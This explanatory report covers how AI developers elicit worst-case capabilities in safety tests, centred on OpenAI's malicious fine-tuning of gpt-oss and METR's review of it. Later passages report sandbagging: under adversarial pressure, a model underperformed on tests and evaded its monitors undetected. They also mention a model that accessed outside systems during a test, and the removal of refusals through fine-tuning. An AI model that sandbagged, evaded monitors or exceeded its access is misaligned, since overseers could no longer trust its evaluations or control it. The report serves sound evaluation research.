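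Later models have scored higher than o3. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* reported that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 had scored under 3%. High scores also cost far less now. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at 2 cents a task, slightly better than the o3 preview did at an estimated $4,560 a task. These scores alone don't show how much either newer model was trained on similar puzzles.

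Testing on private tasks limits how much of a score practice can explain. Faisal (2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks in this year's contest. The best scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. Their programs can run offline, so nobody had to send the tasks to an AI company. The teams may well have trained on thousands of similar puzzles, but their programs still had to solve new ones.

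## What did OpenAI find when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate the worst case?

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A developer can't take published weights back or add safeguards to them later, so before the release OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned that model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but an attacker can train those refusals away.

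Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers wanted to know whether fine-tuning could take gpt-oss-120b to High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether it would then be more capable than the open-weight models attackers already had. They left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to High there and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

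The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The team assumed an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good RL infrastructure, and a computing budget of perhaps a few million dollars, and who could collect training data on harmful tasks. This attacker couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss a good deal further. In the notation used earlier, *B* included a lot of extra fine-tuning but no new pretraining.

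The budget is generous. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. If an hour costs $2, that is $4.2 million, so the imagined attacker could have spent a comparable sum on fine-tuning alone. (The final training run is only part of what it costs to develop a model.)

The team also used the same RL software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Redwood Research's condition for this kind of test was that the evaluators be at least as good as the attackers at improving the model. OpenAI probably met that condition for most attackers in 2025, though not necessarily for later ones.

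In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that developers should specify the attacker before they run a test, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. He proposes six attributes, including technical skill, money and time. OpenAI was fairly specific about skill and money but didn't say how much time the attacker has.

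OpenAI used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI also trained the model on tasks from the dangerous field itself, making one version for biology and one for cybersecurity. This second part is what this report calls fine-tuning on similar tasks. OpenAI released neither version.

### Training on easier hacking challenges

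For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions, which OpenAI had sorted by the level of skill they require. They divided the tasks like this:

| Tasks | Use |
|---|---|
| 264 high school, collegiate and uncategorized challenges | Training |
| Cybench, a separate public set of challenges | Deciding when to stop training |
| Professional challenges | Final test |
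| Five "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks | Final test |

OpenAI dropped a few Cybench challenges that also appeared in its other sets. The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard hacking tools and could browse the web. To stop it from looking up solutions, OpenAI blocked every site it could find that had published one, along with any page that contained the flag, and saw no cheating. The model may still have seen solutions in pretraining, but those would have raised its score both before and after fine-tuning.

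OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. On the professional challenges, the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored 3 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model of the previous spring. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but OpenAI reports in the model card that none did. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the results in the model card are for the released version, which might explain the difference.

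The team also tried several other ways to raise the score:

- They fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions by a precursor to o3.
- They had gpt-oss reword those solutions first, so that it would be imitating something closer to its own style.
- They had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best one.

None of these added more than four points, and none would have brought the model level with o3.

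More attempts would help, but slowly. To estimate how many the model would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for attempts tending to fail in the same way. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 100 attempts achieve only as much as 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

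The team calls this estimate naive, and it probably overstates the model's success rate over large numbers of attempts. The formula always approaches 100%, so it can't account for challenges that the model would never solve. If the team fitted it to the usual 16 attempts per challenge, it also extrapolates to more than 20 times as many attempts. Even 367 attempts would be practical only for an attacker who can test exploits in private, not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

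### Larger gains in biology

The biology version improved substantially on many tests during training. Its training data included public and internal sets of biology questions, web browsing tasks and the examples used to remove refusals. Early versions were furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team also wrote new data for that skill.

The improvement is weaker evidence of new biological ability than the scores suggest. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to fewer refusals and to browsing. On one set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it answered and scored above the experts. These gains would still help an attacker, but much of the improvement could have come without any training on biology.

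OpenAI compared the scores with those of scientists who had relevant PhDs and laboratory experience:

| Test | Expert score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an individual at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, on errors in published protocols | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below both |
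| TroubleshootingBench, on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for an individual at the 80th percentile | Below |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists wrote down protocols they had used themselves but that weren't available online, then described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. This made a model much less likely to have memorized the answers or to be able to find them by browsing.

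The fine-tuned model scored below o3 on all of these tests except tacit knowledge, where it was one point ahead in the paper but behind in the model card. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests and found that the model did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had classified o3 as below High, but METR describes it as close to the High threshold in biology, so scoring a little below o3 doesn't put a model far below the threshold.

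Majority voting didn't help on the tacit knowledge questions. The team also looked for signs that more biology text would help. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining its o4-mini model. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models performed similarly on biology. The team took this as a hint that an attacker couldn't gain much quickly by pretraining gpt-oss on more biology.

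That is weak evidence, because halving a data set leaves plenty to learn from, and the team lists restoring the filtered documents as something that might raise the scores. Stronger filtering may matter more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which removing text related to biological hazards from pretraining made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the related capabilities through fine-tuning than later safety training did.

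### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticize the method before it ran the final experiments. It wanted suggestions relevant to catastrophic risk that would improve the elicitation or add tests, and that would take no more than 14 business days to carry out. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge the model's overall capabilities or whether to release it (METR, 2025). METR read a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method.

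METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, though METR's table adds up to 8. One of the urgent recommendations was to fine-tune on biology data more like ProtocolQA. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score on that test could decide whether OpenAI classified the model as High. In response, OpenAI had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them.

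This example shows why the choice of similar tasks matters. Without the new data, a low ProtocolQA score could have meant either that the model couldn't find such errors or that it had never practiced finding them. The model still scored below the experts after training on the new data, which is better evidence that it lacked the skill, although practice on errors that o3 invented may not be the best preparation for ProtocolQA.

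OpenAI was less willing to strengthen the software around the model. It turned down a recommendation to use best-of-n selection in all the tests, because it had tried something similar in some of them and expected little further gain.

METR's main remaining concern was the thresholds for classifying a model as High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it didn't share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore can't check what score would have stopped the release, although they can see that the model scored below o3.

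The review wasn't fully independent either. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR edit a passage about the thresholds to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says its conclusions didn't change.

### Were the comparisons with other models fair?

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three other open-weight models of the time. Even though OpenAI didn't fine-tune these three, at least one of them came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead both before and after it was fine-tuned.

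This comparison was unfair in the sense that gpt-oss was fine-tuned and its rivals were not. That mostly favored gpt-oss, and so made its release look riskier than it was. If a rival that hasn't been fine-tuned matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, attackers already have a model about as good, and fine-tuning the rival could only strengthen that conclusion. Where gpt-oss led, these results don't show whether it would have kept its lead over a fine-tuned rival.

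OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology with open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues write that the net new harm from the release "is limited" in the version of the paper published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The evidence supports this conclusion better than the claim that the fine-tuned model was below High, which depends on thresholds that nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

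### Why did the hacking practice help so little?

The team thinks there was little left to bring out because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and work through long tasks. The failures they saw fit this explanation, since none were specific to hacking. The model managed its time badly, misread its tools' output and abandoned promising approaches too early. It also never refused in their cybersecurity tests, so training it to comply couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either. Even the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time.

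But weak elicitation would produce the same result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete, covering cryptography well but including no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, and other researchers had done better with software that lets a model delegate parts of a task to copies of itself. The margins of error were also several points wide, enough to hide a modest gain.

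The way the team split the challenges may also have lowered the score. Keeping the professional challenges for the test was a sensible guard against memorization, but a real attacker would have no reason to avoid practicing on them. Training on half of the professional challenges and testing on the other half would have been closer to what an attacker would do, though the smaller test would have made the result noisier.

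There is also some doubt about the refusals, because a check that looks only for outright refusals could miss vaguer ones. When Meta later tested the released gpt-oss-120b on Cybench, it found several "soft refusals", in which the model described a strategy in general terms without carrying it out (*Code World Model Preparedness Report*, 2026). Meta thought this might help explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. But Meta used different software and prompts, so the model may have behaved differently than it did in OpenAI's tests.

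Running the same training on a model with a known hidden ability, such as one password-locked to do badly at hacking, would help distinguish the two explanations. If that model's score recovered, the small gain for gpt-oss would be stronger evidence that little was hidden. If it didn't, the training method would more likely explain the small gain. Even a successful check would provide little evidence about abilities that gpt-oss lacked but an attacker with better data could teach it.

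### Open-weight releases since gpt-oss

The Singapore Consensus now states that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model requires analyzing what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Developers have only partly followed OpenAI's example.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, came closest with Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities, and credits OpenAI with the framework. The company also had four outside organizations test Inkling. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

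Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) both describe using versions with refusals suppressed to estimate what each model could do without safeguards. This corresponds to the first part of OpenAI's method. Neither card describes training on biology or hacking tasks or gives scores for the altered versions, so readers can't judge how hard the company tried.

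Meta tested Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, without malicious fine-tuning. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but said it intended to include such tests in future reports. Meta instead tuned the prompts and settings and gave the model 10 attempts at each hacking challenge. It found that the model was generally no more capable than other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. On Cybench, Code World Model solved 10 of 40 challenges, compared with 11 for gpt-oss.

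That assumption is hard to defend for a model that anyone can download and share. Only one person needs the expertise to fine-tune it, because they can publish the altered weights for others to use without knowing how to train anything. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already done this with many open-weight models. Meta's comparison with other models is a better argument, but it covers the models as released, and fine-tuning can change which of two models is more capable.

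The tests that Meta postponed matter more for its newer models. In October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model built for coding and agentic work. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as ahead of every other American open-weight model. The claim that a model is no more capable than what is already available would therefore be harder to defend for Muse Spark Open than it was for Code World Model.

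Comparing each release with existing open-weight models has another weakness, which Wallace and colleagues raised in 2025. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass, but open-weight models can still eventually reach High. They therefore recommend that developers also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

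## Do AI developers fine-tune on similar tasks in their safety tests?

As far as their public reports show, AI developers rarely fine-tune on similar tasks when a model's weights are secret. They usually test a version that seldom refuses, or correct its score for refusals, and give it good prompts and tools. In 2023 OpenAI promised to go further and fine-tune its models for particular kinds of misuse. It did this for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, but in its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, it names only scaffolding and prompting as ways to raise the scores.

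### How OpenAI's promise changed

Fine-tuning was central to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 draft of its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it would test versions of its models that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. It also grouped risks into categories such as cybersecurity and persuasion, partly because "fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements" might bring out more of a model's abilities in each.

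Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, checked in 2025 whether AI companies were fine-tuning models for their safety tests. He wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions, and that its public reports gave limited evidence that it was doing so. He called OpenAI's aim laudable and wanted every leading company to adopt it, or at least to take some of the smaller steps he proposed. A commenter who had worked on the first tests for dangerous capabilities in 2022 recalled telling colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. The colleagues agreed but said they would use weaker methods for the time being.

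In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the draft with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), under which evaluators try to approximate everything that the attacker they have in mind could get out of a model. They use the model's most capable settings, the best scaffolding available and a version that almost never refuses the test questions for safety reasons. The *Preparedness Framework* mentions fine-tuning only as an example of matching the effort to the access that people will have, which OpenAI would do "if the weights will be released".

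According to Fortune (2025), Adler criticized OpenAI for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework. In its list of changes, OpenAI describes the new passage as more detail on elicitation. Both descriptions are fair, because the new text is more specific about settings and tools but also lets OpenAI skip the promised tests of fine-tuned versions when a model's weights are secret.

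If OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune an existing model, it treats this as a significant change that can require a new assessment. That should put fine-tuning back in *B*, the set of preparations an attacker could carry out, even when the weights stay secret. However, OpenAI says in a footnote that when it fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. Testing a version fine-tuned for a dangerous task would be one of the better ways to find such a reason.

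In the 2025 framework, OpenAI also describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, and promises to account for that uncertainty and reassess its tests as methods improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* is less careful, saying that the company tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". More reasoning usually gives a better estimate of the maximum, but it can't give an upper bound on what the same model could do after fine-tuning.

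The rules may soon change again. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test.

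### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU

Anthropic made a more cautious assumption about access in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It told its evaluators to assume that attackers might get around a model's refusals or steal its weights, and therefore to test models without safety training. At a minimum, Anthropic would fine-tune a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. It had already gone beyond that minimum when it fine-tuned Claude 3 on an earlier Claude's demonstrations. Anthropic would also consider how much a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, expert prompting and further fine-tuning, which is a weaker commitment than measuring the gain. It has revised the policy several times since.

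Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets danger thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A test for such a threshold should therefore measure what the model can do without its safeguards, but the definition doesn't specify whether evaluators should train the model. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind said it would try to give models suitable scaffolding and other augmentations, so that the tests would also cover systems people were likely to build with the models. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, though the company didn't commit to it.

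The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring fine-tuning. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes the risk of underestimating what a model can do. The Code lists fine-tuning as one example, along with prompt engineering, scaffolding and more computing power at test time. Signatories also agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing.

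The Code does not say that the training data should resemble the test. A company could fine-tune a model to follow instructions better and say it had used one of the listed methods. But the company would have more trouble claiming to match attackers who could collect and train on 1,000 relevant examples.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Removing refusals is a smaller step than training a model on the task, and in early 2025 many developers did not report even that. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a survey by the research organization FAR.AI, compared what they published about tests before and after adding safeguards:

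| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Reported | Reported |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 | Reported for a "low-refusal" version | Not reported |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | Not reported | Reported |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2.5 | Not reported | Basic tests only |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not reported | Not reported |

Meta said only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1.

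FAR.AI argues that developers need to test both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, because the first shows how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail and the second shows how likely they are to fail. In its example, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both correctly answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, so a test of knowledge alone would have made them look equally risky. But when FAR.AI turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%.

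In its 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, a practice it now calls flawed. A low score could mean that the safeguards were strong, or only that nobody had tried to get around them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical commentary, also calls the old approach to misuse "deeply confused". Dropping these tests doesn't conflict with FAR.AI's advice that developers attack the safeguards directly.

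FAR.AI's experiments also weaken the assumption that only open-weight models are exposed to fine-tuning. The researchers had no access to the weights of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku or a Gemini model, but they used commercial services to fine-tune all three to comply with harmful requests, with the default settings and three passes through the data. These models are old, and companies may screen training data more carefully now, but an evaluator has to check what a fine-tuning service allows before leaving fine-tuning out of *B*.

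### What the 2026 test reports describe

Refusals can hide much of a model's ability. OpenAI reports that, under standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create proof-of-concept exploits. It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a program that gives vetted defenders fewer restrictions. A developer that tested only the standard version would learn very little about the model's hacking ability.

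When OpenAI tested Astra's knowledge of biology, it used the safety-trained model for the four tests related to the High threshold and counted every refusal as a correct answer. This raised the score on a multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge from 63% to 90%, past the threshold of 80%. SecureBio, which tested Astra separately, left refused questions out of the calculation.

The way evaluators count refusals can change a score considerably. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 20 and gets 48 right. Its raw score is 48%. OpenAI's method counts refusals as correct, which gives 68%. SecureBio's method leaves them out, which gives 48/80, or 60%. Refusals can't make OpenAI's method underestimate the model, but they can make SecureBio's do so if the model refuses the questions it knows most about. Neither method corrects for questions that the model answered wrongly but would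 have got right after some practice.

That might matter for one of the High tests, ProtocolQA, which is about errors in published laboratory protocols. Astra scored only 45% on it, even with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 54%. METR had urged OpenAI to give gpt-oss training data more similar to this test. The result didn't change Astra's classification, because the model passed the other three tests and OpenAI treated it as High anyway.

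For the new tests related to the Critical threshold, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, which lacks the usual training to refuse. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, against a threshold of 0.60. In a test of predicting how well coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals evidently didn't keep these scores low, but the results don't show what Astra could do after training on similar predictions.

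Some of the tests give the model similar examples without fine-tuning it on them. In one, Astra received a programming environment and measurements for 5,000 variants of a virus's outer shell, and had to predict the results for 1,100 others. It could fit a statistical model to the 5,000 examples, but its own weights stayed the same. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the measurements, compared with 0.29 for a simple baseline and a threshold of 0.60. This is a fair test of what a user could do by giving Astra a data set, but it is a poor substitute for fine-tuning when the task is to troubleshoot an experiment or plan a long attack.

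Anthropic explains that Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while its twin, Mythos 5, has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November models. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that METR reported on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2, the less restricted of the two.

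Anthropic has also used helpful-only versions of its models to test whether they can run online influence campaigns. It reports that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the level needed to run one autonomously. It also used a helpful-only version when it tested Mythos 5.1 for the same ability.

People who test the public versions have to work with the safeguards in place. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Opus 4.8 took over those tasks partway through. The evaluators reported one comparison using only the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and another that also included the ones Opus 4.8 took over.

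| Model and test | How the evaluators handled refusals |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, tests for High in biology | Counted refusals as correct |
| GPT-6 Astra, new tests for Critical in biology | Also tested a helpful-only version |
| GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio's knowledge tests | Left refused questions out |
| Claude Opus 5, influence campaigns | Also tested a helpful-only version |
| Claude Fable 5, Agents' Last Exam | Tested the public version, with and without mixed tasks |

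None of these methods involves training the model on tasks like those in the test. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers' tests, suggests that earlier practice was similar. Its example of the elicitation setup for one company's hacking tests is the ability to run Bash and Python, which involves giving the model tools rather than training it.

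The omission matters more when a developer concludes that a model is below a capability level than when it concludes that the model has reached the highest one. OpenAI found that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity after the model discovered unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and exploited them without expert guidance. Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so fine-tuning couldn't have raised that classification. But OpenAI also concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, and an untested gain from fine-tuning could overturn either conclusion.

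The same goes for its successors. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes determinations that both GPT-6.2 models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, and that Astra, but not Sol, is High in AI self-improvement. Better elicitation could therefore still change Sol's result in two of the three categories.

### Reasons for leaving it out

OpenAI says that elicitation should match the access attackers will have. For a model with secret weights, this principle depends on the weights staying secure. OpenAI has encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them, whereas Anthropic, in its 2024 policy, told evaluators to assume that theft was possible.

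A commenter on Adler's review objected instead that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the developer releases it, because people keep building better scaffolding and fine-tuning the model for specific tasks. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialized versions for internal use and don't seem to test those either, although those versions might outperform the general model.

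The commenter's point is a good reason to repeat tests, but a weak reason for leaving out a method that attackers could use the day they got the model's weights.

Some specialized versions are now available outside the companies that made them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders to confirm that exploits work and do advanced research on software flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber may differ from the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol mainly in what it refuses. If OpenAI also trained it to be better at this work, it is the kind of version Adler wanted companies to test, and its scores would indicate the worst case better than Sol's.

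Time is probably another obstacle. OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up, with occasional slower, deeper studies. OpenAI didn't give this as a reason to drop fine-tuning, but fine-tuning a separate version of the model for each danger before every release would slow releases down.

Fine-tuning may be starting to require less human labor, however. PostTrainBench Lite, one of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement, gives an agent five hours and one H100 chip to fine-tune a small open-weight model for a benchmark such as GSM8K or HumanEval. The agent chooses the data and the training method, and is scored on how much of the gap between the base model and its instruction-tuned version it closes. Fine-tuning a model as large as Astra takes far more computing power, but agents that do well on this test could do some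 of the work for both evaluators and attackers.

Sandbagging, when a model underperforms on purpose, gives developers a reason to fine-tune even when the weights are safe. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by using elicitation that overcomes it or by assuming a conservative upper bound. Reading the model's chain of thought may not be enough to detect sandbagging. In adversarial experiments where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught. OpenAI has not reported that Astra underperforms on its own initiative.

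Mowshowitz nevertheless worries about sandbagging in GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored slightly lower than its predecessor on the High-level biology tests. A small drop could easily have an innocent cause, such as a change in safety training. If the drop disappeared after OpenAI fine-tuned both models on similar questions, that would suggest the newer model had not lost the ability, but it wouldn't prove that either model had been sandbagging.

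### What outside evaluators can do

Independent testers now often get model versions with fewer safeguards, as FAR.AI recommended for government institutes in 2025. They would need additional access to train a model themselves, and METR's list of access for GPT-5.6 Sol did not include it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit, had similar access to GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that it tested several variants built on the same checkpoint but with different safeguards. One had OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, and another, which OpenAI has not released, had no biological safeguards. SecureBio doesn't mention a variant trained to be better at biology.

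This access was still useful. SecureBio found that an early variant without the classifiers rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. It told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. A tester with only the public product would have missed the problem, because the variants with full safeguards refused all of these requests.

The schedule left little time for training. SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, gave OpenAI preliminary findings on October 30 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. METR's example protocol would take about a month, so an outside team would need earlier access as well as permission to fine-tune.

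Britain's AI Security Institute also examined GPT-6.2, and Mowshowitz discusses the misaligned behavior it found. Its researchers had already made a strong case for training access with their blind test of sandbagging. They could run that test because the models were versions of Llama, whose weights anyone can download and train.
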